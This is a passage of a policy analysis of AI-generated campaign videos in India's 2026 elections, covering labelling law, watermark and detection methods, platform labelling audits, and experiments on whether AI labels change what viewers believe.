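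The AI video of a dancing V. D. Satheesan, Kerala's chief minister, appeared long after the elections, so only the IT Rules could apply to it. Kumar's *Power outage sparks AI meme fest, ‘pookie’ CM Satheesan in the crosshairs* (2026) reports that Abijith, a young man from Thrissur, made it in five hours. Its disclaimer said that the video was entertainment and that its creators did not mean to insult or defame anyone, according to Prokerala's *Was dancing better than Mohanlal and Vijay* (2026).

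Open Magazine concluded that there was "no automatic answer" to whether the video was illegal. The difficulty is the phrase "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event", part of the definition of synthetic content that Freshfields quotes.

On one reading, a video is synthetic content if the man on the screen looks like the real Satheesan, however absurd the scene. The word "or" supports this reading because it makes a lifelike person enough, even if the event is not believable. So does MeitY's example of an AI image showing a person at an event that never happened, which doesn't require the event to be plausible.

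The other reading is that the rules cover only videos that viewers might believe are real. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government information portal, says the definition covers media that "may deceive viewers into believing that it is genuine". On that reading, a video that everyone recognises as a joke falls outside the rules and needs no label.

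The choice between the two readings affects a lot of campaign humour. The clips of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin competing in Kerala's election needed a platform label on the first reading but not on the second. A lifelike video of Annadurai would have raised the same question if it had been uploaded again in April, since voters knew he was dead. The picture-quality reading seems closer to the text and is easier for platforms to apply, because reviewers can judge a face more reliably than they can guess who will get a joke. It would put labels on many harmless jokes, but labelling a joke is much less restrictive than removing it.

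Politicians do dance with their supporters, so the dance itself isn't absurd, and the video probably needed a label on either reading. Abijith's disclaimer may not have satisfied the rules, because Instagram has its own duty to display a prominent notice. A disclaimer in a caption can also disappear when someone copies the video.

If an opposition party had posted the dance video without a disclaimer in the week before a vote, it would have broken the Commission's labelling rule, which has no exception for jokes. No court seems to have decided how the amendment applies to satire, so platforms still have to guess how to treat it.

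### Clear breaches, arguable cases and lawful videos

No authority seems to have ruled publicly on whether any of these videos needed a label, so the verdicts in the table are the author's reading of the rules. They assume that the video had no label, except in Satheesan's case. They cover only labelling, so a video that needed no label could still have broken the law on hate speech or defamation.

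| Video | Posted by | Platform label under the IT Rules | Party label under the Commission's rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annadurai endorses Vijay | TVK, September 2025 | Not yet in force | No election under way | Lawful |
| Sarma shoots at Muslims | BJP Assam, 7 February | Not yet in force | Doubtful, before 15 March | Probably lawful |
| "Evil Queen" | BJP youth wing, 10 March | Probably not needed | Doubtful, before 15 March | Arguable |
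| AI manifesto reels | BJP, Congress and DMK, almost certainly after 15 March | Needed if lifelike | Needed | Clear breach by the parties |
| Kabir recording | Trinamool, 9 April | Depends on the editing | Depends on the editing | Arguable |
| Sari turns into hijab | BJP West Bengal, 10 April | Probably not needed | Needed | Clear breach by the party |
| Basu takes a bribe | BJP candidate, 28 April | Prohibited, so a label may not have helped | Needed | Clear breach by the candidate |
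| Gogoi in a skullcap | Surrogate meme page in Assam, around the campaign | Needed if lifelike and posted after 20 February, unless prohibited | Not needed without a proven party link | Arguable |
| Satheesan dances | Citizens' page, September 2026 | Probably needed | No election under way | Arguable, despite the disclaimer |

How clearly a video breaks the Commission's labelling rule has almost nothing to do with how much harm it could do. A film about a welfare scheme on the DMK's Instagram account broke the rule more clearly than the video of Sarma firing at Muslims did. An auditor who counted only missing labels would record the welfare film and the Basu forgery as one breach each.

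## Why labels did not reach viewers

Staff at the BJP, Congress and the DMK knew that AI had made their parties' manifesto films and could have put "AI-Generated" across the top of the picture without any special technology. People running anonymous pages had less reason to disclose their use of AI, so labels on their videos depended on platforms detecting the AI, which platforms did badly. In an audit published three weeks before the first votes, Instagram labelled only one in seven AI test images. Some AI videos are hard to detect, but platforms also missed files that still carried a machine-readable mark.

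### Four ways to mark or spot an AI video

A visible mark is text or a logo in the picture itself. Viewers need no software to see it, and it stays in place when someone forwards the file, but anyone can crop it out or cover it with a caption. It can also be easy to miss. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts and found a visible mark on 31. On 14 of those, the only mark was a small Gemini symbol in the corner.

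The main open standard for provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that supports it attaches a "manifest", a list of statements about the file's origin, any edits and whether AI was involved. The software signs the manifest with a digital certificate and ties it cryptographically to the file, so that later tampering can be detected. But companies choose whether to use C2PA, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). So although an intact manifest is good evidence of a file's history, viewers can't conclude anything from a missing one.

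An invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive copying that wipes the metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that by September 2026, files from OpenAI and the video company Runway also carried SynthID. But the watermark doesn't show what the AI did, so a real photograph retouched with a Google tool could test positive.

Detection software looks for traces of AI in the picture or sound, so it doesn't need a mark. Developers train it on real and synthetic examples, and it scores how closely a new file resembles the synthetic ones.

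| Method | What a positive result shows | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | Someone marked the video as AI | Cropping or covering |
| C2PA metadata | Who signed the file, and which edits they recorded | Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads |
| SynthID | A participating company's tool made or edited at least part of the file | Generators that don't use it |
| Detection software | The file resembles known AI output | Compression, noise, and unfamiliar generators or languages |

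None of these methods shows whether a video's message is true.

### From the generator to the upload

A video can lack a label from the moment it is generated. BOOM reported in *BJP Is Normalising AI Hate* that its test videos from Google's Veo 3 came with no label or warning. Those tests predated the February 2026 amendment, which required generators to add a label. By September, the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with Gemini had a visible watermark, C2PA metadata and SynthID, while files from Luma, another generator, had only a visible watermark. A campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computer can usually leave out all such marks.

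More labels are lost during editing. A campaign worker typically joins several clips, adds music and slogans, crops the result for a phone and exports it as a new file. Adobe's programs can preserve C2PA data through these steps, but many others remove it, even when the editor isn't trying to hide the video's origin. An executive at a social media company told Business Standard that even a non-technical person could remove a watermark or label "within minutes". The company benefits if the rules seem unworkable, but the executive was right about this. Meta had made a similar point to the government's committee on deepfakes, according to a spokesperson quoted in Entrepreneur India's *India’s New IT Rules Clamp Down On AI-Generated Content and Rampant Misuse*.

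Editing also produces videos that combine real footage with AI-generated shots, such as the "point blank" video of Himanta Biswa Sarma. Even if the SynthID watermark had survived in the AI shots, a single label on the whole post would not have told viewers which shots were AI-generated.

The IT Rules require a large platform to ask uploaders whether a video is synthetic and then check their answer. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, detect AI-generated content by looking for the marks that generators attach. This kind of check misses a video if editing has removed the marks.

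The check can also fail when the marks are still there, because companies use different formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the body that maintains metadata standards for the news industry, describes these differences in March 2026. Meta AI put a plain "digital source type" tag in its files, while Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read the plain tag but not C2PA, while LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA but not the plain tag. Pinterest looked for both, but Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

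This technical failure would not be hard to fix. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, said that platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

### How often platforms labelled AI posts

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first large audit of labelling. In autumn 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. Meta did not dispute the findings, and Google did not respond.

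Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results on 18 March 2026 in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The results depended partly on the generator and on the device used for the upload.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test in September with a wider range of generators. They asked ten tools for a lifelike image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools made only images or only videos. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

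| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is too large to be chance, but the two tests used different generators and may have treated labels hidden in a menu differently. If much of the jump is real, most of Instagram's misses in March were fixable within six months, which is evidence against blaming them on the limits of the technology.

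In September, all seven uploads of Gemini files got a label, but only one of seven from the generator Kling did, although Kling's files also contained AI metadata. YouTube labelled a Luma video that had no machine-readable mark, probably because of a detection system it introduced in May, after the elections.

Neither test was about India, and neither covered Facebook, where Indian parties post heavily. Both also used almost unedited files from the generator, which are easier to detect than an edited campaign reel. For a more realistic measure, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected public posts by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", then checked a sample by eye. They found 43 realistic fakes, a broader group than deepfakes of real people, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. The reviewers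 also failed to identify five AI posts that already had a platform label.

People scrolling past a labelled post may not see the label. Of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, only 60% on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest. In April, while the elections were under way, MeitY proposed that labels stay visible for the whole duration of the content, according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY proposes stricter disclosure rules for AI generated content* (2026). This would make hidden labels easier to see, but it would not help with videos that were never labelled.

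### Reposts and private WhatsApp groups

A platform normally displays its label in its app, not in the video itself, so the label disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts to check which marks remained. The platforms had removed most of the original marks, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read. Only TikTok, which India banned in 2020, consistently wrote its own labels into the files.

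Labelling is harder still on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages from end to end. Only the devices of the people in a chat can read them, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can't scan a forwarded video on its servers. The duty to ask uploaders for a declaration also seems to be written for public posts and fits private messages badly. If Instagram correctly labels a fake video of a candidate, a supporter who shares the link sends people to the labelled post, but one who saves the video and forwards the file sends it without the label. WhatsApp then compresses the file, which makes the fake harder to detect if a suspicious recipient sends it to a fact-checker.

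This matters in India because much political material ends up in such groups. DAHRD described them as the last stage of the network it traced in Assam, and the fake ricin video of November 2025 spread through them. Nobody knows how many campaign videos lost their labels as they spread, because outsiders can study private groups only when members donate their messages.

The Election Commission's 10% label is clumsy, but unlike a tag on Instagram, it stays with a video through downloading, compression and forwarding if the party makes it part of the picture and nobody crops it out.

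### Detectors on compressed clips and Indian languages

Once a video has lost every mark showing that it was made with AI, detection is the only way left to identify it. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious material from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that the experts could not reach a reliable result in 36% of the force's cases, for reasons including poor-quality files and unsuitable training data. People probably send in the cases they can't settle themselves, so the failure rate for ordinary AI videos may be lower. But these experts have better tools and more time than a platform checking millions of uploads.

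WITNESS used these cases to develop its TRIED benchmark, which is a checklist rather than a scored test. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) presents the checklist, which covers whether a detector works on low-quality files and across languages, explains its results, is affordable and gets regular updates. The paper also describes free online detectors that classified an AI image as fake, then as authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution. Screenshots of AI images and re-recorded AI audio caused similar mistakes.

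Many detectors were also trained on English or Spanish speech, or on videos of one person talking to the camera. In one WITNESS case, a purported phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer, overlapping voices hampered the analysis. TRIED doesn't give accuracy rates for Assamese, Bengali, Malayalam or Tamil, and nobody seems to have published them for compressed campaign videos. Detectors therefore probably do worse on videos from these elections than on English test clips, but nobody can say by how much.

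Better training data would probably help detectors. anlen and Wojciak cite a benchmark of real-world deepfakes on which both free and commercial detectors did badly. The free ones improved significantly after more training on similar material.

A detector also has to avoid labelling real videos as synthetic, which is difficult at scale. Entrepreneur quotes a critic of the rules who says a detector built by C-DAC, a state computing centre, is at most 89% accurate. If it were 89% accurate on both real and synthetic videos, and a platform received 1,000 uploads, 100 of them synthetic, it would catch 89 of the synthetic videos but also flag 99 of the 900 real ones. More than half of its flags would be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 were synthetic, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 109.

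A platform can reduce false alarms by acting only on very high detector scores, but then it misses more AI-generated content. The amendment sets no acceptable rate for either error. In its comments on the draft, WITNESS asked MeitY to drop automated verification altogether because detection "is not an exact science". That is a fair objection to penalising anyone on a detector's score alone, but the request goes too far if verification includes checking for SynthID or a valid C2PA signature, which are much more reliable when present.

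Many AI companies don't offer a way to check their own output either. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies, and it fooled all but one.

### What Meta, Google and X said they were doing

The companies said little about India's rules. Nine days before the rules took effect, Meta, Google and X did not respond to questions for an article carried by TechYes, a technology site. Most of what the companies had promised either predated the rules or applied worldwide.

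Meta announced in 2024 that it would add "AI info" labels when it detected "industry standard AI image indicators" or when users disclosed AI, The Quint reports. Facebook and Instagram gave users a tool for tagging AI content, according to Oneindia's *Facebook, Instagram, and YouTube Introduce Tools to Identify AI Content*. But the 2024 promise is narrower than the Indian rule, because Meta could keep it without labelling edited videos that had no surviving indicator and whose uploaders did not disclose AI. Meta's general policy also did not require users to label AI images, though India's rules cover those that look real.

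Google already required people posting on YouTube to disclose realistic AI content and had added a tool for this in March 2024, according to The Mainstream (2025). Ministry officials said in November 2025 that the leading platforms were still building systems to detect AI content uploaded without a label.

**X** started furthest behind. It had abandoned C2PA under Elon Musk, according to TechYes' *X is working on ‘Made with AI’ labels*, and had no AI labelling system nine days before the deadline. An app researcher spotted an unfinished "Made with AI" switch on 22 February, two days after the deadline. X was still preparing to introduce it in early March, according to BuzzInContent's *X introduces Made with AI label for creator posts* (2026). It is unclear whether the switch was working when people voted. By August X offered the label and added some automatically, but it did not explicitly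 require users to label AI content or explain how it detected such content.

The government may have eased the pressure on platforms to label AI content just as the campaign began. MeitY's secretary had ruled out extensions in February. Yet on 11 March, four days before the Model Code took effect, TelecomLive's *Social media companies to get time to build audit-ready AI labelling* (2026) reported that the government might give platforms time to prepare before enforcing the labelling rules. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* reported that it had already done so. Both stories relied on unnamed officials quoted by The Economic Times, and MeitY does not seem to have announced a grace period. If there was one, platforms still had a legal duty to label during the elections but little reason to fear penalties for failing to do so.

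The government became tougher over the summer. *India warns Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that in August it was pressing platforms to police AI content, with Meta as the immediate target. Government sources said Meta needed people who better understood Indian languages and culture, according to *Meta must follow Indian law, not just global policies* (IANS, 2026). That might help moderators recognise a hateful video, but it would not fix a missing C2PA check.

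### WITNESS's objection to the identifier

WITNESS argues that even perfect compliance would give people the wrong information. The amendment only requires the unique identifier to point to the "computer resource of the intermediary", meaning the service involved. WITNESS wants a record of what people and AI each contributed and how the file changed. Without that record, real footage that a journalist subtitled with AI could carry the same kind of identifier as a fabricated video of a riot.

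A record of how the point blank video was made would have been much more useful, since it could have separated the real shots of Sarma from the invented ones. Such a record might also have settled whether someone used AI to clean up the Humayun Kabir recording or to change his words. But these records exist only if people use tools that keep them. Some cameras have digitally signed their pictures since Leica introduced the first in 2023, but someone secretly filming a politician is unlikely to have one. The identifier could also help investigators by showing them which company to ask about an anonymous forgery. WITNESS worries that the government could use identifiers to trace critics in the same way, since the rules do nothing to prevent it.

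WITNESS also objects that the amendment doesn't require a common standard or a digital signature, so each company can invent its own format and nobody can reliably tell whether someone has altered the identifier. The confusion over formats in March 2026 strongly supports the first point. California's law avoids that problem by requiring provenance data to follow a widely adopted industry standard, without naming one.

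A common standard alone would not be enough. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that images from Meta's own AI site did not seem to carry C2PA data. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading promoter of the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. In those cases, the platform has detected the AI and chosen not to tell viewers.

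Developers of downloadable AI models have no matching duty to embed provenance data. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* and WITNESS both say this of AI developers in general, which seems a little overstated because rule 3(3) appears to cover companies that run generators online.

### Technical limits and choices

The parties' official accounts are the strongest evidence that technology was not the main obstacle. Parties did not need a detector to know which of their own videos were made with AI, and Congress in Assam had labelled a few of its AI posts in December.

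It is less clear whether Instagram asked the parties' social media teams, when they uploaded the unlabelled reels, if the videos were synthetic. If it did, the teams must have answered wrongly, and if it did not, Meta failed to do the easiest thing the rules required. Nobody seems to have recorded whether Instagram asked, although anyone with an Indian account could have checked in a minute.

Fact-checkers also found that some fakes still carried detectable watermarks. SynthID still worked on the fake pictures of Narendra Modi and on the Bratya Basu forgery. Rizwan reports that several detectors also flagged a supposed CCTV picture of the former BJP MP Locket Chatterjee at a Trinamool office, with Hive giving a 99.9% likelihood that it was AI-generated. These are BOOM's successes, so they don't show how often such checks work. A fact-checker can spend hours on one file, but a platform can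 automate the search for a known watermark.

Better technology would therefore prevent a good share of the failures on public pages. If more generators used durable watermarks and every platform checked for them, a clip made with a popular tool would usually get a label when a meme page posted it, even if the page had edited it or copied it from elsewhere. Detectors trained on Assamese and Bengali material would catch some of the rest. A determined forger with a downloaded model would still be able to avoid a label. Most videos forwarded on WhatsApp would also go unlabelled unless Meta checked them on people's phones, which would raise serious privacy concerns.

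Better detection would not make parties label their own videos, or make platforms label obviously unreal ones, which the IT Rules don't cover. For official accounts, the easiest remedy is for someone at the party to add a two-word label before posting.

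## Whether labels or videos changed what voters believed

Experiments in the United States and Britain suggest that an AI label makes people somewhat less likely to believe a false post but leaves much of the post's influence intact. Whether the AI videos of 2026 changed any votes is unknown, because nobody seems to have run a study that could measure this. Experiments on labels can't settle the question, since a label could reduce belief in a video that would not have changed any votes, and a labelled video could still win votes.

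Nobody seems to have tested these labels on Indian voters. The best evidence comes from studies of American and British volunteers, who often judged fictional people they had no prior opinion about.

### Labels, belief and persuasion

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI image, either without a label or with one of several labels. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. This effect is small; if the answers followed a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. A label that described the image as manipulated lowered belief by about twice as much (0.27). In the second experiment, the largest reduction (0.34) came from a label that mentioned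 AI and also warned that the image could mislead people.

None of the Election Commission's three labels includes a warning that the video could mislead. This is sensible because the rule also covers honest films about welfare schemes, but a forgery would also carry a label without that warning, which is the weaker kind.

The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Other experiments that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that AI labels can reduce engagement, which would give parties a reason to leave them off.

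Viewers who doubt that a scene happened may still be persuaded by its message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference, even though over 90% of the people who saw a label believed it. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two points compared with no label.

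Gallegos and colleagues tested written arguments, and an argument about student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A video of a riot, however, seems to be evidence that the riot happened. Their result therefore applies best to videos like the Assam BJP's reel about the Ahom burial mounds, whose message doesn't depend on whether the pictures are real. A label would probably make such a reel only slightly less persuasive.

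Parties have some reason to fear that viewers will read "AI-generated" as "false". In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, but also made participants more hesitant to believe true ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labelling a text article similarly made it seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults.

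### Warnings on fake confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran the experiment closest to the Bratya Basu forgery, in which a West Bengal minister appeared to take a bribe. They made a 60-second deepfake of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe while apparently being filmed in secret in a bar. For another experiment, they made a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat. They also filmed real versions with actors. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake.

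The table shows the share of participants who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

About 10% of the people who saw a version of the bribe video with the incriminating words drowned out reached the same conclusion. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of participants who accepted the warning that the video was fake still used it as evidence of guilt.

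These percentages are rough because each group had only 34 to 60 people. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as part of the story. Someone who is introduced to a fictional official and then shown his confession could reasonably guess that he is guilty in the story. Voters in West Bengal, by contrast, already had opinions about Basu and his party.

A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It included two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In the video they used, an AI-generated witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Some participants were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false", which is much blunter than "AI-Generated". They rated the politician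 less guilty than people who saw the video without the warning, but guiltier than people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover that mentioned the witness's fraud convictions. The warning and voiceover together removed only about half of the video's effect.

The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. Real labels are often small tags or sit behind a menu, so they would probably have less effect. But Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts what people know about a familiar politician.

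The researchers also expected British participants to trust the witness less when she had an Indian accent, but participants trusted her more. They tentatively suggest that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. If this also holds in India, Bengali speakers might catch a poor voice clone in Bengali but miss one in Hindi. This would be worth testing because campaigns often use AI to translate speeches.

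### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling some AI posts can make unlabelled ones more convincing. In two experiments with 11,044 participants in total, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that people who had seen labels on some political news posts thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images.

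This effect was probably small in India in April 2026. Viewers have to see labels fairly often before they take a missing label as a sign that a video is real, and Instagram had labelled only one in seven test images the month before. The effect could grow as platforms get better at labelling. If Instagram labelled four out of five AI videos, viewers would have good reason to rely on its labels, and the unlabelled fifth video might fool more people than it does now.

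A general warning about deepfakes doesn't solve this problem, because it makes people suspicious of real videos too. An earlier experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people one deepfake and four real videos and warned them that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% flagged just the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video.

### Why views and results don't measure votes

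DAHRD counted 45 million views of the videos in Assam, but view counts don't measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Many viewers of a pro-BJP page already support the BJP, and Instagram shows them more of what they have watched before. So even if a survey found that people who watched the Politooons reels were more likely to vote for the BJP, the reels might have had no effect on them.

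The election results are also weak evidence of whether AI videos changed what voters believed. The BJP won Assam and West Bengal after posting hostile AI videos, but Congress lost badly in Assam after using AI in a larger share of its December posts than the BJP did. In Tamil Nadu, the DMK and the TVK both posted AI clips almost daily, and the DMK lost power to the TVK. Voters were also reacting to prices, corruption, alliances and candidates, and there is no way to observe how West Bengal would have voted if the parties had campaigned without AI.

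A valid test would compare similar voters who differed only in what they saw. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch one of four things:

- an AI campaign video without a label
- the same video with a label
- a conventional film with the same message
- a video that has nothing to do with politics

Comparing the first two groups would show the label's effect. Comparing the first and third would show whether using AI made the message more effective, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether the message worked at all. The researchers should ask about voting at least a week later, because an effect that appears right after a video may fade.

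The test would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a party's vote share, and about 4,400 in each group for a three-point change. A small survey that found no effect could therefore easily have missed a one-point change, which can decide a close seat.

Showing people hateful videos just before they vote would also be hard to justify. A better design for those videos might be to recruit people who already follow pages that post them and pay a random half to mute the pages during the campaign. This would measure how all of the pages' posts, not just the AI videos, affect followers.

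### The sceptics of 2024 and Pal's argument

After India's 2024 general election, some observers concluded that people had worried too much about deepfakes. *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, an essay published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, argued that parties had used AI mainly to connect with voters and that it had been a "net positive for democracy". By one estimate, parties spent $50 million on authorised AI content, including personalised videos that told voters which government benefits they had received. Participants in the *Generative Propaganda* study also described a lot of voter outreach and political memes. Some Indian campaigns tailored videos to viewers' caste and occupation, which could be quite persuasive without deceiving anyone.

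The sceptics had good evidence about how parties used AI but had not measured its effect on votes. The essay calls the spending "largely successful" without showing that it won any votes. Video generators have also improved much since 2024, so the lack of convincing deepfakes that year is weak evidence about 2026.

Joyojeet Pal, a misinformation researcher, thinks politicians no longer care whether such videos look real. He told Bellingcat that AI helps to "cement polarised opinions" by quickly supplying material that fits what people already believe. If he is right, labels will do little, because the videos reinforce beliefs even in people who know the videos are artificial.

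Some evidence suggests that how realistic a video looks does affect whether people believe it. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Americans found a video less credible when it had visible deepfake flaws, although they learnt just as much from it. But each version of the experiment used only one video, and the experiment did not test committed supporters watching their own party's material, which is the case Pal has in mind.

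Even if Pal is right, the videos could still have affected the elections. Angrier supporters may be more likely to vote, or to take a neighbour to the polls, so a party could gain votes without converting opponents. A survey that counted only people who switched parties would miss this. Pal's account is plausible and fits the Clark and Lewandowsky result, but it is an expert's judgement that nobody has tested on these videos.

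### Harm to minorities

The monitors' concern about anti-Muslim videos applies even if the videos changed no votes. A Muslim family in Assam can be frightened or humiliated by a governing-party video that portrays people like them as invaders. The videos Bellingcat describes used skullcaps and lungis to distinguish "infiltrators" from citizens. Teaching viewers to identify "infiltrators" by their clothes is dangerous in a country that deported thousands of alleged illegal migrants to Bangladesh in 2025, reportedly including Indian Muslims. Nobody has shown that the videos caused any deportation or attack.

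Zenith Khan, a data analyst who worked on the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's report on AI images, told Bellingcat that such material has the most impact when people are "emotionally charged". In December 2025, protesters in Bangladesh beat to death Dipu Das, a Hindu garment worker. Days later the BJP's Assam unit posted a video with the words "Save Hindus" and a picture of Das's face with AI-generated tears streaming down it. Viewers who learned from an AI label that the tears were fake would still have had little reason to feel differently about the killing, which was real.

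The videos may also do harm in Bangladesh. Zobaida Nasreen, an anthropologist at Dhaka University, told Bellingcat that viral anti-Muslim videos from India spread quickly there and stir up hostility towards India. Mohammed Zeeshan, an international affairs expert, said that Bangladeshi Hindus suffer most from the resentment. A video made in the name of saving Hindus could therefore put some Hindus in Bangladesh at greater risk.

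The Schneier on Security essay argues that this kind of harm comes from the hateful rhetoric and not necessarily from the AI. That is largely right, since most of the hateful BJP posts that Bellingcat found contained no obvious AI. It is a good reason to apply hate-speech law to every kind of post, but it doesn't make the harm smaller. AI does make one practical difference, according to Bharat Nayak, a disinformation researcher. When someone passes off old footage as new, people can find out where and when it was filmed, but an invented scene has no original to find.

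### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can claim that AI made the recording. The advantage of dismissing real evidence this way is called the liar's dividend. The real videos in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments give a rough idea of its size. When the researchers falsely told participants that the genuine bribe confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. For the influencer's confession, the share fell from 83% to 79%, which could easily be chance. A politician with an obvious motive to lie would presumably convince fewer people than a researcher's warning did.

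False suspicions of AI use can also hurt honest news outlets. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and they rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower. Labels did little to correct the mistake. Some of these participants may have already distrusted the outlet and so been quicker to suspect AI.

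The best-known claim of this kind in the 2026 campaign was Humayun Kabir's, that the recording of his supposed deal with the BJP was fake. If the recording was genuine, he was trying to use the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake, but nobody has established that it was genuine. Either way, Kabir gained little from the claim, since his ally still left him.

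Politicians can deny real footage without mentioning AI. BOOM's *Bengal Election* describes a clip in which Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, credited a famous slogan to the wrong historical figure. Pradeep Bhandari, a BJP spokesman, shared an edited video to claim that Adityanath had never said it. The original livestream shows that he made the mistake and then corrected himself.

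### The soldiers from Bangladesh

On 30 April, the day after West Bengal finished voting, the Indian government's fact-checkers at the Press Information Bureau (PIB) debunked a video that supposedly showed Indian soldiers beating civilians there. According to News On AIR's *Govt debunks claim on Indian Army assaulting civilians* (2026), the PIB called the video "fake and AI-generated" and also said it was an old video from Bangladesh. These explanations conflict, because footage of a real beating is not AI-generated. In its post on X, as quoted in The Week's *West Bengal elections* (2026), the PIB called the video old and misleading but didn't mention AI, so the state broadcaster, News On AIR, may have added the AI claim by mistake.

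The footage was almost certainly real. In *No, This Video Doesn't Show Civilians Being Assaulted During West Bengal Polls*, Anika K traced the clip to Law TV, a media company in Dhaka. Law TV had posted it on 15 February, three days after Bangladesh's general election, with a caption about the army's brutality towards civilians on election day. Manoj (2026) found the same source in *Old video from Bangladesh falsely shared as a lathi charge*.

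This clip is easy to confuse with a video of a Bangladeshi army drill that BOOM had debunked a week earlier. In *Bangladesh Election Drill Video Passed Off As TMC Ruckus In WB Polls*, Das (2026) traced the drill to a primary school in Dighinala, where a banner in the background read "Election Exercise". The Quint's *Clip From Bangladesh Viral as Lathi Charge by Armed Forces* is about a third video.

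| What the video shows | Earliest source found | False claim in India |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers beating civilians | Law TV, 15 February | Indian soldiers attacking civilians in West Bengal |
| An army drill at a school in Dighinala | Local news reports, 9 February | Indian soldiers stopping Trinamool supporters from seizing polling booths |
| Soldiers charging a crowd in Brahmanbaria | Jamuna TV, 12 February | Armed forces charging "rioters" in West Bengal |

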